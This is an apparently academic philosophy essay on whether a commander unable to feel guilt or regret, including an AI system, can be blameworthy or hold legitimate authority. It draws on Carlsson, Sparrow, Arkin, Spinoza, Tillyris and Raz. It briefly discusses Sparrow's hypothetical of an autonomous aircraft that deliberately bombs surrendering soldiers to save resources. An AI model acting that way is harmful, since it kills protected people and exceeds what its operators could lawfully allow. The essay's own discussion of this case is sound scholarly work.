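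In *Blameworthiness as Deserved Guilt*, Carlsson offers a principled reason for tying blame to guilt. He begins with a view he attributes to Peter Graham and Pamela Hieronymi, that resentment is appropriate whenever its target showed ill will or a lack of respect. People can resent someone privately without harming her, so they need not ask whether she deserves it. On this view, a commander who felt nothing could be fully blameworthy. Carlsson objects that the view does not explain why people may express their blame, which often hurts. He considers Phineas Gage, whose personality changed after an iron rod went through the front of his brain, and imagines him making a cruel joke at Mary's expense. Mary can truly say that Gage showed ill will, but if she berates him, he might plausibly object that he does not deserve it after his accident.

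Carlsson also rejects the view that blameworthy people are those who deserve to have others express resentment towards them, because the same rebuke can hurt one person badly and another not at all. In his example, John and Paul commit similar crimes without any excuse. John is prone to guilt, and a scolding makes him miserable, while Paul is seldom bothered by guilt and shrugs the scolding off. Carlsson thinks they deserve to suffer equally because they are equally to blame, and no form of scolding will guarantee that. He concludes that to be blameworthy "just is to deserve guilt", which he takes to be painful by nature.

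The example of Paul counts against using this view to argue against unfeeling commanders. Paul rarely feels guilt but deserves as much of it as John does, so how much guilt people deserve does not depend on how easily they feel it. Carlsson is writing about people who do not feel guilt, rather than people who cannot. But it isn't obvious why being unable to feel guilt would stop someone from deserving it, when a bankrupt person still owes money he cannot pay.

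The comparison with debt is closer in a later paper, Carlsson's *Deserved Guilt and Blameworthiness over Time*. Carlsson imagines two people who have done equally serious wrongs, only one of whom has since felt guilty. He thinks that person is now less blameworthy because they have already felt some of the guilt they deserved. By this reasoning, a commander who could never feel guilt would remain blameworthy for a wasteful order for the rest of her life, which might make her a worse commander but would hardly put her beyond blame.

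Defenders of the argument have two replies. Carlsson says that when people deserve to feel guilty, others have some reason to make them feel it, normally by blaming them. Nobody could act on that reason with a commander who cannot feel guilt, so blaming her might seem pointless. But people also blame the dead, who cannot feel guilt.

The better reply is that Carlsson excuses people who cannot recognise moral reasons, because they do not deserve to suffer for acting badly. If people who cannot feel guilt also cannot recognise moral reasons, the unregretting commander is exempt after all. But she is then exempt because she cannot recognise those reasons, and her lack of guilt is only a sign of this.

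### Punishing something that cannot suffer

The argument about machines starts from punishment instead. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asks who would be responsible if an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombed a column of soldiers who were trying to surrender. The aircraft is working properly and may have calculated, for example, that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. Sparrow thinks that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, because otherwise "we treat our enemy like vermin". Grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and what the reasons were. He is writing about enemies, but the families of soldiers whose own side sent them to die surely have at least as strong a claim.

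He finds nobody who can fairly be blamed for what the aircraft did. Its programmers may have warned the buyers about its limitations, and if it learns from experience, they could neither predict nor control its actions. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their adult children do. The officer who launched it might accept responsibility, as officers do for artillery shells that land off target, but this becomes less fair the more the aircraft really chooses its own targets. If the machine cannot be responsible either, there is a responsibility gap, where an autonomous system has caused harm for which nobody can fairly answer. Whether a human superior could answer for a machine's orders, and not just for its attacks, is a further question.

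Sparrow argues that the machine itself cannot be held responsible. Holding someone responsible means treating them as a proper object of praise or blame, and therefore of reward or punishment. People could restrain, damage or destroy a machine, or dock its wages if it were paid. Sparrow thinks this might satisfy a desire for revenge, but would be punishment only if the machine suffered in a way that people found morally compelling. If it later turned out to be innocent, they would have to feel that they had seriously wronged it and owed it compensation. He acknowledges that he assumes, rather than proves, that punishment requires suffering.

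People who think that punishment is for deterrence can reject that assumption. They only need an agent that changes its behaviour to avoid a penalty. Sparrow himself allows that an intelligent robot would have something like desires, and that frustrating them might work as a punishment. A psychopath who wants to stay out of prison can respond to threats too. But a threat can also keep a dog off the sofa, and we don't think this makes the dog accountable to its owner. Deterrence might make an unfeeling commander safer and still leave the bereaved with no one to blame.

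The idea that punishment expresses condemnation is more promising. A court could strip a commander of her rank and declare publicly that she had wronged the dead. The families and other soldiers would hear this whether or not she felt anything. This idea would also make sense of punishing people who have no remorse. Baxter writes in *Moral Responsibility and the Psychopath* that, in practice, courts may treat a lack of remorse as evidence of bad character and give a longer sentence because of it.

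Darwall quotes a passage in which John Stuart Mill says that to call an act wrong is to imply that the person ought to be punished for it, whether by law, by other people's opinion or by his own conscience. An agent with no conscience could still be punished by law and by other people's opinion. But it makes sense to condemn only something that is capable of doing wrong. A defender of unfeeling commanders therefore has to explain, without appealing to feelings of guilt, why they are capable of doing wrong, as an officer is and a landslide is not.

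Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers. Children make their own decisions in battle, so the adults who send them do not fully control what they do. But the children are not responsible either, because they cannot understand the full moral significance of their actions and so cannot connect a punishment with their crime. Sparrow thinks that autonomous weapons will also be more than tools but less than responsible agents. Yet children can suffer terribly. If they are not responsible, it must be because of what they fail to understand, so the comparison does not show that a responsible agent must be able to suffer. It does not rule out a responsible machine that understands the wrong it has done and feels nothing about it.

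Zárdai (2023), in *Why Autonomous Agents Should Not Be Built for War*, would rule out that possibility. He argues that machines without capacities very like ours cannot be responsible for killing, while machines with those capacities would be so like us that building them to fight would be cruel. Sparrow similarly argues that machines capable of suffering would have become soldiers, whose deaths ought to trouble us as much as anyone's. But Zárdai assumes that a machine with all the other capacities needed for responsibility would also be conscious. Without that assumption, somebody could perhaps build a responsible machine that had no feelings.

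### Psychopaths as a test case

Psychopaths are a useful case because they lack guilt but can still suffer and reason about what they want. They are usually diagnosed with Robert Hare's Psychopathy Checklist, which gives scores from 0 to 40. In *Psychopathy, Moral Reasons, and Responsibility*, Ramirez reports that most people score 5 or 6 and that the threshold for a diagnosis is between 25 and 30, depending on the country. He also describes "successful psychopaths", who stay out of prison and sometimes do very well in companies or politics. Some have probably become officers.

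Gary Watson and David Shoemaker think that psychopaths are not accountable, even though their cruel acts are attributable to them. Watson holds that to blame someone is to make a demand of them, and that it makes little sense to address a demand to someone who cannot take it up. Baxter reports that Shoemaker considers psychopaths not accountable because they cannot be motivated to comply with the relevant reasons.

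Baxter reaches a similar conclusion. He argues that people are not responsible for failing to act on reasons they cannot recognise as reasons. Psychopaths, in his view, cannot recognise the reasons that come from other people's interests, needs and concerns, so they are not responsible for failing to act on them. He thinks they cannot recognise these reasons because their emotional deficits leave them unable to see other people as valuable.

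If Baxter is right, a psychopathic officer could still be to blame for many things, such as misreading a map or losing a battle through vanity. But he would not be responsible for treating his soldiers' lives as worthless, which is what the twelve would most want to hold him responsible for.

It is hard to know whether psychopaths fail to recognise such reasons, because many of them can say that murder is wrong. Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Are Psychopaths Responsible?*, describes how he and his collaborators tested prisoners' automatic reactions instead. They used a priming task, which measures how seeing one word affects people's reactions to what comes next. In prisoners with low psychopathy scores, words for moral wrongs automatically set off a negative response. In those with high scores, this effect was much weaker or absent, although unpleasant things with no moral content affected them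 in the usual way. The responses took less than a second, so prisoners could not easily fake them.

Sinnott-Armstrong concludes that psychopaths know the rules but do not appreciate that breaking them is wrong. He thinks courts should treat them somewhat like the legally insane, confining them securely without punishing them. The experiment is good evidence that psychopaths lack something, but I doubt that they lack appreciation. He borrowed the method from research on implicit bias, which finds that people who sincerely believe in racial equality can still have automatic reactions that conflict with their belief. Few people would say that someone with such reactions does not appreciate that racism is wrong, or excuse that person for discriminating. Likewise, a psychopath might lack the quick reaction but still be able to grasp, on reflection, that other people's interests matter.

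Attributionists think that psychopaths can be to blame even if they grasp nothing of the kind. Matthew Talbert thinks that someone who knowingly hurts a person for a trivial reason shows contempt by treating that person's objections as if they didn't matter. Blaming him may not change him, but Carlsson reports Talbert's view that it can still be a "defiant declaration" of the victims' moral standing. T. M. Scanlon understands blame as a change in one's relationship with a person because of the attitudes he has shown. Neither view requires the person to feel anything. The families of the twelve might therefore take some comfort in being able to withdraw their trust from a callous commander and tell her why, even though she would never feel remorse.

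Carlsson replies that people can have good reasons to protest against someone who is not blameworthy. He also thinks debates about free will are not about Scanlon's kind of blame, since even people who deny free will can accept that an act damages a relationship. So Watson and Scanlon may disagree more about which responses to call blame than about psychopaths.

But they seem to disagree about whether a psychopath's disregard for people counts as contempt. Neil Levy, as Baxter summarises him, thinks it does not, because someone who doesn't understand what it is to be a person cannot act with the necessary attitude towards one. A tourist who walks across a sacred lawn without knowing it is sacred does damage but shows no contempt. But if the worshippers had begged him to stop and he kept crossing the lawn to save ten seconds, most people would resent him, even if he still couldn't see why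 it mattered to them. A psychopath is usually more like the tourist in this second case, since he knows that his victims object and may even make use of the fact.

Ramirez takes a middle position. He accepts that psychopaths are not morally responsible, because they are blind to moral reasons, but thinks they can still deserve hatred, contempt and even punishment for how little they value other people. If that is enough accountability for command, a psychopathic officer could meet the requirement. Soldiers might reasonably object that being allowed to despise their commander does little to protect them.

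Jeanette Kennett compared psychopathy with autism. Many autistic people find it hard to tell what others are thinking or feeling, yet many are conscientious and go to great trouble to treat others fairly. Kennett took this to show that moral agency depends on a concern to do what there is reason to do, including what other people's interests give us reason to do. On her view, psychopaths' main defect is that they lack this concern, and their lack of empathy matters less. A commander who had this concern could presumably recognise what she owed the twelve without sharing their feelings.

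Psychologists distinguish reading other people's feelings from caring about them, and many autistic people who struggle to read others are upset to learn that someone is in pain. They can also feel guilt. The comparison with autistic people therefore shows that a moral agent can be bad at reading minds, but not that it can lack moral feelings altogether. Baxter adds that empathy helps people develop the ability to see others as valuable. But people may not need empathy to use that ability once they have it, and an agent that acquired the ability in some other way may not need empathy either.

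### Agents that might answer without feeling

Several recent works consider whether an agent could lack feelings and still be responsible. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that people normally assume that anything with responsibilities also has rights, because harm to it matters. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) describes one camp that would count a sufficiently complex AI system as a moral agent if it could reason, interact and make normative judgments. The opposing camp thinks that current systems lack consciousness or moral understanding, or that they only behave in line with reasons without acting for them.

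List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, separates responsibility from consciousness. For him, an agent has free will if it acts on goals and beliefs, has alternatives to choose from, and controls its actions through those goals and beliefs. An AI system could meet all these conditions without experiencing anything. List does not think this would make it morally responsible, because responsibility also requires a capacity for moral thought, which most animals lack. But he doesn't require that the agent be able to suffer.

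Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, argue that a system without feelings could even be a person in John Rawls's political sense. Rawls's persons have two capacities, one for a sense of justice and one for a conception of what is good in life. The sense of justice matters more for command. It involves understanding and applying principles of justice, and acting from them rather than just in accordance with them. On their reading, Rawls cared about whether people would keep to the principles when it no longer suited them, so feelings are not needed to separate real commitment from convenient obedience. People could test a machine for this, for instance by comparing its choices when it was in a majority with its choices when it was in a minority. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar do not think that current systems have either capacity, or that future ones will develop them by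 accident.

Their argument concerns political standing, not whether such a machine would be fit for punishment, but it gives a reason to doubt the third premise. A commander with a sense of justice could explain an order to the families of the twelve in terms they could accept, or admit that she had no such explanation and that they were right to complain. If accountability is a relation between people who can make and recognise claims, as Darwall thinks, it is hard to see what pain would add. Whether the commander's admission would amount to guilt is a separate question.

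Another reason to doubt that a machine could take part in this relation comes from *Asymmetric Communication*, which compares human conversation to a game in which people keep score of everyone's commitments. An AI system's words enter the game and people assess them, but the system keeps no score itself, so on this view it has no standing in the game. A commander like that might produce a perfect apology without committing itself to anything. This would disqualify it even if it could suffer, while a machine that did keep score might qualify without being able to suffer.

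A machine might also be able to lose something that mattered to it without being hurt. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) lists several theories on which a being without consciousness might still matter morally. On some of them, it is good for a being to get what it wants. If one of those is true, frustrating an unfeeling commander's aims could be a real penalty, and people would owe it something if they had punished it by mistake. That would meet part of Sparrow's test. It would not satisfy a relative who wanted the commander to feel remorse for what it had done, but sending a remorseless human officer to prison would not satisfy that wish either.

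## The view that a commander is better without regret

The Stoics would say that suffering does a commander no credit, even if the relatives of the twelve might want it, because a perfectly wise person would never regret anything. Seneca, a Roman Stoic who advised the emperor Nero, defended this view of regret in a treatise on giving and receiving favours. He imagines a critic asking what a wise man should do if he has promised a gift to someone who turns out to be ungrateful. If he gives it, he knowingly does something he ought not to do, and if he refuses, he breaks his word. The critic thinks the wise man will have something to regret either way.

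Seneca argues that a wise man undertakes everything on the tacit condition that nothing happens to prevent it. If he promises a gift to someone who turns out not to deserve it, he can withdraw it without inconsistency, because his promise assumed that the person deserved it. He has no regrets because he made the best decision he could at the time and always knew that bad luck might spoil the result. Seneca reasons the same way about battle. A soldier may mistake a comrade for an enemy and strike him, but this will not happen often or be the soldier's fault. This leaves no room for agent-regret, which Williams expected even of a blameless lorry driver.

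Seneca does expect people to correct their mistakes. In one of his stories, a landowner nurses a shipwrecked soldier back to health, and the soldier then asks his king, Philip of Macedon, for the landowner's estate. Philip, busy with a war, grants the request without looking into it. When the landowner sends him a furious letter, Philip returns the estate and has the soldier branded. Seneca approves, because he thinks only pride makes people stick to a decision they know was wrong. He also says that if he had promised something small to an ungrateful man, he would hand it over to punish himself for his rashness and remind himself to be more careful. So Seneca, who did not claim to be perfectly wise, saw a use for something like regret.

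In *When should we regret?*, McQueen (2017) defends a similar view for ordinary people. He thinks they should resist regretting any decision that made sense given the values they held and the reasons they could have known about at the time. For example, Kim is an investment banker who enjoyed her work for years but now wishes she had become an environmental activist. She may have good reason to change jobs, but she has no reason to reproach herself for her earlier choice. By the same reasoning, if the commander learned after the battle that the enemy had never planned to cross the bridge, she should not regret her order unless she could have known this when she gave it.

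But McQueen also thinks that people should accept their regret when they decided badly, because it can help them decide better next time. A commander who cannot regret anything cannot follow this advice. McQueen's standard may also be too lenient. Briley (2019), in *The Normative Justifications of Regret*, imagines Fred, who grew up believing that he had to answer disrespectful looks with violence, and ended up injured and in jail. Since young Fred acted on his values, McQueen's view implies that the older Fred should not regret the violence. An officer who once cared more about glory than about his soldiers' lives could excuse his early attacks in the same way, although other people suffered for them.

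### Repentance and reason

Spinoza made a more general argument against regret in his *Ethics* (1677). He wrote that repentance is not a virtue and does not arise from reason, and that someone who repents is "twice wretched" (Part IV, Proposition 54), having given in first to a bad desire and then to sadness. For Spinoza, virtue is the power to act from one's own understanding, and sadness reduces that power. He also defined repentance as sadness about an act people believe they chose freely, and he thought nobody chooses freely in that sense.

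A few propositions later, Spinoza argues that reason alone can lead people to do anything an emotion can lead them to do. If he is right, the commander could write to the families, see that they receive pensions and change her tactics simply because she saw good reason to. The pain of regret would burden her without helping her do any of this.

Spinoza, however, qualifies this in his note to the proposition about repentance. People seldom live by reason, he says, so repentance, humility, hope and fear do more good than harm, and since people are bound to go wrong, it is better that they go wrong in that direction. He asks what could unite or restrain weak-minded people if they were all proud and ashamed of nothing, and warns that "the mob is terrifying, if unafraid." He thinks this is why the biblical prophets, who cared about the common good, recommended repentance so strongly. He similarly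 compares shame to pain in an injured limb, which shows that the limb has not rotted. In his view, someone who feels shame is unhappy but better than a shameless person who has no wish to live honourably.

Spinoza was thinking mainly of the common people, but there is no reason to exempt rulers. In his unfinished *Political Treatise*, he criticised writers who attribute to the masses alone faults that everyone shares, and remarked that ruling makes people proud. A ruler who always followed reason could do without repentance, but other rulers need it at least as much as their subjects do, since they can do more damage and have fewer people to fear. Spinoza's argument therefore supports preferring commanders who are guided by reason instead of regret, but not commanders who merely lack regret. He would presumably have ranked a psychopathic general below a remorseful one.

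Bittner (1992), in *Is It Reasonable to Regret Things One Did?*, revived the argument that regret only adds a second misery to the first. People usually answer that the second misery is useful, because those who regret a bad act are less likely to repeat it. Bittner thinks this answer confuses two kinds of people who don't regret what they did. A heartless person sees nothing wrong with the act and will probably do it again. A reasonable person understands what he did and knows that it was bad, and although "it just does not pain him", he has everything he needs to do better.

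Briley doubts that anyone can recognise their own act as bad without pain. He argues that people cannot see something they have done as a violation of their own values without some emotional response, so the pain is part of the recognition. This may be true of human beings, but it would not follow that it is true of every possible agent. Bittner's argument may therefore work better for a machine than for the people he had in mind, provided that a machine could recognise an act as bad.

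The legal philosopher John Gardner objected to asking what regret is for. He thought a person's life should feel as good as it is and no better, so someone who has done serious wrong ought to feel that their life is worse for it, whether or not the feeling does any good. That may well be right about the commander's own life, but it gives the next twelve soldiers little reason to care whether she feels regret, since they mostly want to know how she will use them.

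They might even prefer her not to feel regret, because regret can distort judgement. Briley cites experiments in which people took greater risks after realising that their earlier caution had lost them a larger reward. A general who regretted holding back last week might gamble with soldiers' lives this week. Regret can also discourage action. In *The ‘constitutive thought’ of regret*, Scarre warns against becoming so paralysed by past mistakes that one avoids acting, although he thinks that moderate regret helps people to act more wisely. A commander who could not feel regret would avoid both dangers, but she would need another source for any wisdom that regret provides.

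### A commander said not to repent

One of the prophets Spinoza had in mind might have been Samuel. In 1 Samuel 15, God orders Saul, the first king of Israel, to destroy the Amalekites, including their children and animals, but Saul spares their king and the best of the livestock. God tells Samuel that he regrets having made Saul king, and Samuel tells Saul that God has given the kingdom to someone better. Samuel adds that God does not lie or repent, because he is not a human being. Yet the chapter ends by repeating that God regretted having made Saul king. All three statements use the same Hebrew verb, though many English translations use different words for it.

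Perhaps Samuel means only that God will not reverse his decision to reject Saul, in which case God can regret things and has done so. Augustine preferred to say that God's "regret" is a change in how he deals with people, not in God himself. On this view, God takes the kingdom from Saul and sends Samuel to anoint David, as someone who regretted appointing Saul would, but he does not feel sorry about it. This is close to what this report calls functional regret. In this story God regrets choosing a disobedient king, but nobody suggests that he might regret ordering the killing.

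Augustine's reading fits the doctrine of divine impassibility, according to which nothing in the world can act on God or make him suffer. Aquinas argued that God cannot feel sorrow, because people feel sorrow when something bad afflicts them and nothing bad can afflict a perfect being. Anselm asked how such a God could be compassionate, and answered that people in misery feel the effects of God's compassion, while God feels no emotion. Most theologians who accepted the doctrine believed that Christ suffered on the cross, but only in his human nature.

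The German theologian Jürgen Moltmann thought that being unable to suffer would make God less than human. As a teenager he had served with an anti-aircraft battery in Hamburg, where a bomb killed the friend standing next to him. In *The Crucified God* (1972), he argued that a being who cannot suffer cannot love either, because anyone who loves people can be hurt by what happens to them. He also pointed out that someone can accept suffering freely, out of love, and that this is no sign of weakness. Defenders of impassibility, the doctrine that God cannot suffer, had assumed that the only alternative was for God to suffer against his will, as people do.

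Defenders of the doctrine can reply that God's love is a constant will for people's good, which suffering would not improve, and that a drowning person needs a rescuer who is not also drowning. This is a fair reply about rescuers, but it is less convincing about a commander who has put people in danger. Moltmann's objection, however, concerns whether God can love, and believers might think they owe their creator obedience whether or not he can suffer. If so, the objection would not settle who has the right to command.

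The sage and the impassible God are unreliable models for human or mechanical commanders, because the sage never decides badly and God never makes mistakes, so neither has anything to regret. An agent's inability to feel regret does not show that it is closer to perfection, just as never apologising does not show that a person is always polite. A commander who makes mistakes and cannot regret them lacks the wisdom that made regret unnecessary for the sage. Scarre is harsher, saying that a person who never feels agent-regret must either have done nothing or have acted in an unreflective, even boorish way.

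An agent that is always right may still have something to regret. The order to hold the bridge was correct, but most of the twelve died. If Williams is right that people can regret the losses from a choice they would make again, an unerring commander could regret those deaths. Her judgement was already sound, so she would have needed more power to prevent them. An omnipotent commander could have saved all four hundred and twelve people.

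### Hoederer and the politician who does not suffer

Tillyris defends politicians who make hard choices without anguish, though he doesn't assume they are infallible. He rejects what he calls, following Derek Edyvane, the "no pain, no gain" hypothesis, that good politicians must suffer when they dirty their hands. Walzer is one of his main targets. Tillyris argues that this requirement is hard to sustain because politics keeps presenting people with such choices, and the country may lose the conscientious politicians it wanted. Those who suffer each time may gradually stop noticing that they are doing anything wrong, or they may leave, as Tim Farron did when he resigned as leader of Britain's Liberal Democrats in 2017, saying he felt torn between his Christian faith and his role as a political leader.

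A commander in a long war may order hundreds of people into danger, and if she grieved fully for every death, she might well break down or go numb. An agent that never suffered would not be worn down in this way, so its later orders need not be more callous than its first. But if it started out indifferent to its soldiers, it would stay indifferent.

Tillyris's model is Hoederer, the Communist leader in Sartre's play *Dirty Hands*. Hoederer wants to make a deal with the party's political rivals. Hugo, a young idealist, is horrified, although he doesn't object to bloodshed for a pure enough cause. Hoederer tells him that purity is for monks and says of himself, "I have dirty hands. Right up to the elbows." Tillyris thinks philosophers often quote this speech but pay little attention to how calmly Hoederer delivers it. Hoederer knows the harm his choices do and lies when he must, but he is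 not torn between his duty and what he wants, because he has chosen a political life and accepts what it involves.

Tillyris uses a distinction from the philosopher Stuart Hampshire to explain how Hoederer can be calm without being callous. An experienced politician has "guilty knowledge", meaning she expects to have to choose between evils and recognises what she has given up, but she need not feel guilty. Hampshire and Isaiah Berlin thought that the virtues of private innocence and those of political leadership belong to different ways of life, and that no one can fully have both. On their view, a leader who agonises over her lost innocence has not properly accepted the life she chose.

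One objection is that anyone who sees a serious moral cost will be torn, and that being torn hurts. Tillyris replies that this treats inner conflict as a kind of illness. He traces the idea to Plato, who thought that a healthy soul is harmonious, and contrasts it with Heraclitus's view that conflict is a normal and even invigorating part of life. People might find conflict painful partly because they believe something has gone wrong with them, and in that case their pain isn't evidence that anything has gone wrong. This seems right, but a leader may also be in pain because she is thinking about the people she has harmed, and that pain doesn't depend on what she believes about inner conflict.

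Tillyris's main historical example is Winston Churchill, who wrote of the "inward excitement" that comes from "a prolonged balancing of terrible things". Tillyris describes him as aware of the moral costs of bombing German cities but free of anguish about it. But in a footnote he cites Alex Bellamy's view that nothing shows Churchill had moral concerns about the bombing when it began. If Bellamy is right, Churchill may have been calm only because he had not yet seen a moral problem. This is a serious difficulty for the whole approach, because calm guilty knowledge can look like indifference from the outside.

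Tillyris also lists a decision to let Coventry burn rather than reveal that Britain could read German codes. Most historians reject this story because the decoded messages did not identify Coventry as the target in time. If it were true, it would be an excellent example of a leader sacrificing his own people.

Hoederer can care about people, and he accuses Hugo of failing to: "You don't love men, Hugo. You love only principles." His example therefore doesn't show that an agent unable to regret could lead well. Tillyris requires politicians to recognise the harm they do and remain committed to the public good, and he allows feelings a place in politics. A commander without feelings might still meet those requirements. It would have to see the deaths of the twelve as a real loss and want something for its soldiers or its country, in whatever sense a machine can want things. Hampshire's delight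 in political calculation is less reassuring, because although soldiers may be glad that their commander isn't paralysed by grief, few would be glad to hear that she found the balancing exciting.

### Machines without fear or revenge

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist who has done research for the US Army, proposed something similar for weapons. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), he argued that robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than human soldiers do. Frightened soldiers shoot too early, and soldiers who have just lost a friend sometimes take revenge on civilians. A robot would feel neither fear nor anger, and would not need to protect itself, so it could hold its fire until sure of its target, even at the risk of being destroyed. Arkin designed an "ethical governor", a part of the control system that blocks any proposed attack that would break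 the laws of war or the rules of engagement.

Arkin wanted robots to have some of the functions of emotions. With his colleague Patrick Ulam, he also designed a component that simulates guilt. If an attack causes more unintended damage than predicted, the system's guilt value rises, and as it rises, the robot loses the use of more of its weapons. The design does not require the robot to feel anything. So one of the best-known advocates of unemotional soldiers thought they would need a form of functional regret. He opposed particular emotions, such as fear and vengefulness, and his arguments against those do not apply to guilt.

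Many critics think that autonomous weapons should not kill however well they behave, some because no soldier would then suffer over the killing. Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer object that a military that uses these weapons hands over the moral burden of killing, so that no soldier has to bear it. Heller, in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), replies that these critics compare machines with an idealised human. In a firefight, soldiers mostly want to survive and have little time to think about what it means to take a life. Some feel the burden later, but others don't, particularly if they kill from a distance. One drone pilot said that remote combat was "like a video game" and could get "a little bloodthirsty".

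This reply works against anyone who thinks that human soldiers always suffer for killing. A critic could answer that they ought to, and that the pilot's remark is appalling for that reason. Heller's other reply is that a person who can suffer is still involved. In his view, an autonomous weapon decides nothing, because it follows targeting rules that people gave it, and the person who programs or activates it may suffer over what it does. This concedes a good deal to the critics. If it matters that someone in the chain of command can suffer, Heller has shown only that it need not be the weapon, and he has not defended a chain of command in which nobody can.

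Some of these arguments carry over to commanding one's own soldiers. Heller is right that machines should be compared with real people, and real generals have wasted lives out of anger, vanity or fear for their careers. A machine with no reputation to protect might call off a failing attack more readily. Heller's point about soldiers also applies to officers. Some officers are untroubled by casualties, and armies do not usually conclude that those officers' orders were void.

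But an enemy soldier has no duty to let a weapon kill him, so to defend using the weapon, Arkin and Heller need to show only that its attacks would be lawful and would do less harm than the alternatives. A commander, by contrast, claims that the twelve are bound to obey her, and making fewer mistakes than other officers does not by itself give her the right to be obeyed. If Heller's claim that machines do not decide also holds for a machine that gives orders, then the machine isn't really commanding anyone, and the soldiers are obeying whoever set it up. The claim is plausible for a weapon that compares camera images with a database, but less so for a system that draws up its own plans.

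Arkin's strongest argument depends on the robot being the one at risk. It can wait when it is unsure about a target, and if it waits too long, the army loses a machine. The commander at the bridge can hold back only by risking the lives of the four hundred, and if she acts, the twelve will probably die. Her own fear is unlikely to be the main problem, since she may be miles away. Soldiers want her to be reluctant to sacrifice other people's lives, and designing a machine without fear or a desire for revenge does not give it that reluctance.

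An ethical governor would also have few rules to enforce, because the laws of war protect civilians and prisoners in detail but contain very little about how many of her own soldiers a commander may risk. Heller quotes the philosopher Bradley Strawser's principle that it is wrong to order people to take unnecessary lethal risks, even for a just cause. This would help a little, since it would forbid sending the twelve if a robot could hold the bridge instead. But when no robot is available, somebody still has to judge whether the bridge is worth their lives.

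## The view that authority rests on good orders or on a rightful office

Soldiers can have reason to obey a commander because she probably knows better than they do what the situation requires, or because her post entitles her to give orders. Philosophers have built theories of legitimate authority on each reason, and the main theories don't mention regret. If one of them is right, the twelve could owe the same obedience to both commanders at the bridge, as long as the commanders give good enough orders or hold their posts rightfully.

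### Raz's service conception

In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks what could justify subjecting one's will to another person's. He answers with the service conception, which holds that an authority is legitimate when following it helps people act on the reasons they already have. Its central claim, the normal justification thesis, is that someone normally has authority over a person who is "likely better to comply with reasons which apply to him" (as quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy) by treating the orders as binding than by trying to follow those reasons directly.

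The soldiers must have these reasons before anyone gives an order. If the twelve had reason only to stay alive, no order to hold the bridge could be legitimate. But for Raz, people's reasons can go beyond self-interest. Taxpayers already have reason to contribute a fair share to the common good, and a government helps them do so through a fair and efficient tax system. Soldiers presumably have a similar reason to protect the rest of their army, and a commander who can see the whole battle works out which of them should take the risk.

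According to *The Service Conception* (Kirby, 2017), the authority must also try to weigh the reasons that apply to its subjects. This condition excludes some agents that cannot regret. A machine that treated soldiers as equipment would not be weighing their reasons, even if it happened to give the right order. A commander who counted the soldiers' deaths as a serious loss would meet the condition even if she could not grieve.

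Under Raz's pre-emption thesis, soldiers should not weigh again what their officer has already weighed. Raz also accepts an independence condition, because sometimes it matters more that people decide for themselves than that they decide well. A team of government psychologists might choose better friends for someone than he would, but he should still choose his own. Perhaps people should also decide for themselves whether to go to a nearly certain death, which would explain why armies sometimes ask for volunteers. But then neither commander could legitimately order the twelve to stay, since the condition compares deciding for oneself with obeying anyone at all.

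### Fewer mistakes and worse ones

Suppose, for illustration, that soldiers choose rightly in 60 of 100 situations when they act on their own judgement, in 80 when they follow a commander who can regret, and in 90 when they follow one who cannot. Both commanders pass Raz's test, because it compares obeying with acting on one's own judgement. If the soldiers have to choose between the commanders, they should follow the one who cannot regret, provided Kirby is right that Raz's conditions are meant to pick out the best means of acting on one's reasons.

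The same figures help explain the pre-emption thesis. Suppose that each situation offers only two options and that the soldiers' mistakes are unrelated to the commander's. The soldiers will disagree with the unregretting commander in 42 of the 100 situations, and she will be right in 36 of these and they in 6. If they obey her only when they agree with her, they are following their own judgement and will be right only 60 times. Critics say it cannot be rational to ignore the facts of a particular case. Raz replies that people should look out for clear mistakes and otherwise obey. If the soldiers caught three of her ten mistakes and wrongly rejected one good order, they would be right 92 times.

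So far each mistake has counted the same. Now suppose that each mistake by the soldiers or the regretting commander kills ten people, while each of the unregretting commander's ten mistakes kills thirty. In 100 situations, 400 people would die if the soldiers followed their own judgement, 200 if they followed the regretting commander, and 300 if they followed the unregretting one. The unregretting commander would still pass Raz's test, although the soldiers would do better to follow her colleague. If each of her mistakes killed more than forty people, the soldiers would do better to follow their own judgement, and she would have no authority over them.

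Her worst mistakes might also all be of one kind. Suppose that in 20 of the 100 situations, as at the bridge, someone has to decide whether to sacrifice a few soldiers for the rest. She gets only two of these wrong, but each mistake kills 200 people. Her other eight mistakes kill ten people each. The soldiers, deciding for themselves, would get 8 of the 20 wrong and 32 of the remaining 80, and each mistake would kill ten people.

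| | Lives lost in 20 decisions about sacrifice | Lives lost in 80 other decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers' own judgement | 80 | 320 |
| Unregretting commander | 400 | 80 |

Raz thinks that someone can have authority over some matters and not others. The unregretting commander would therefore have authority over routes and supplies but not over sacrifices. Her order to hold the bridge would not bind the twelve, even though it was right, because soldiers who follow her when she orders sacrifices lose more lives than they save.

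This result is odd, and it depends on how finely one sorts the situations. If her two disasters both happened at night, she might regain her authority over sacrifices by day. Still, people who worry about commanders without regret can use the result to express their worry in Raz's terms, by saying that such a commander is most likely to go badly wrong when she has to decide whose lives to give up. Evidence about how such agents behave could show that claim to be false.

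The soldiers might not have that evidence. Kirby quotes Raz as saying that "to exist authorities must be knowable", meaning that people must be able to find out whether an authority meets the conditions. A commander who causes a disaster in 2 of every 100 situations has a better than even chance of getting through thirty without one, and her soldiers would then see an excellent record. They would also know much less about how an agent without regret tends to go wrong than about how ordinary officers do.

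Kirby argues that Raz's work supports both answers to whether subjects must hold a reliable belief that their authority is legitimate. If they must, people who obey are still relying on their own judgement about whom to follow, as Raz wants. If they need not, a government could have authority over citizens who have false beliefs about what is good for them, which Raz also seems to want. An army would probably prefer the second reading, since it cannot release every soldier who doubts the general. But on that reading, a commander who cannot regret her choices would have authority simply because she was reliable, even if nobody had any reason to trust her, and it is hard to see how her soldiers could be at fault for not knowing that she was reliable.

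### "What makes you boss?"

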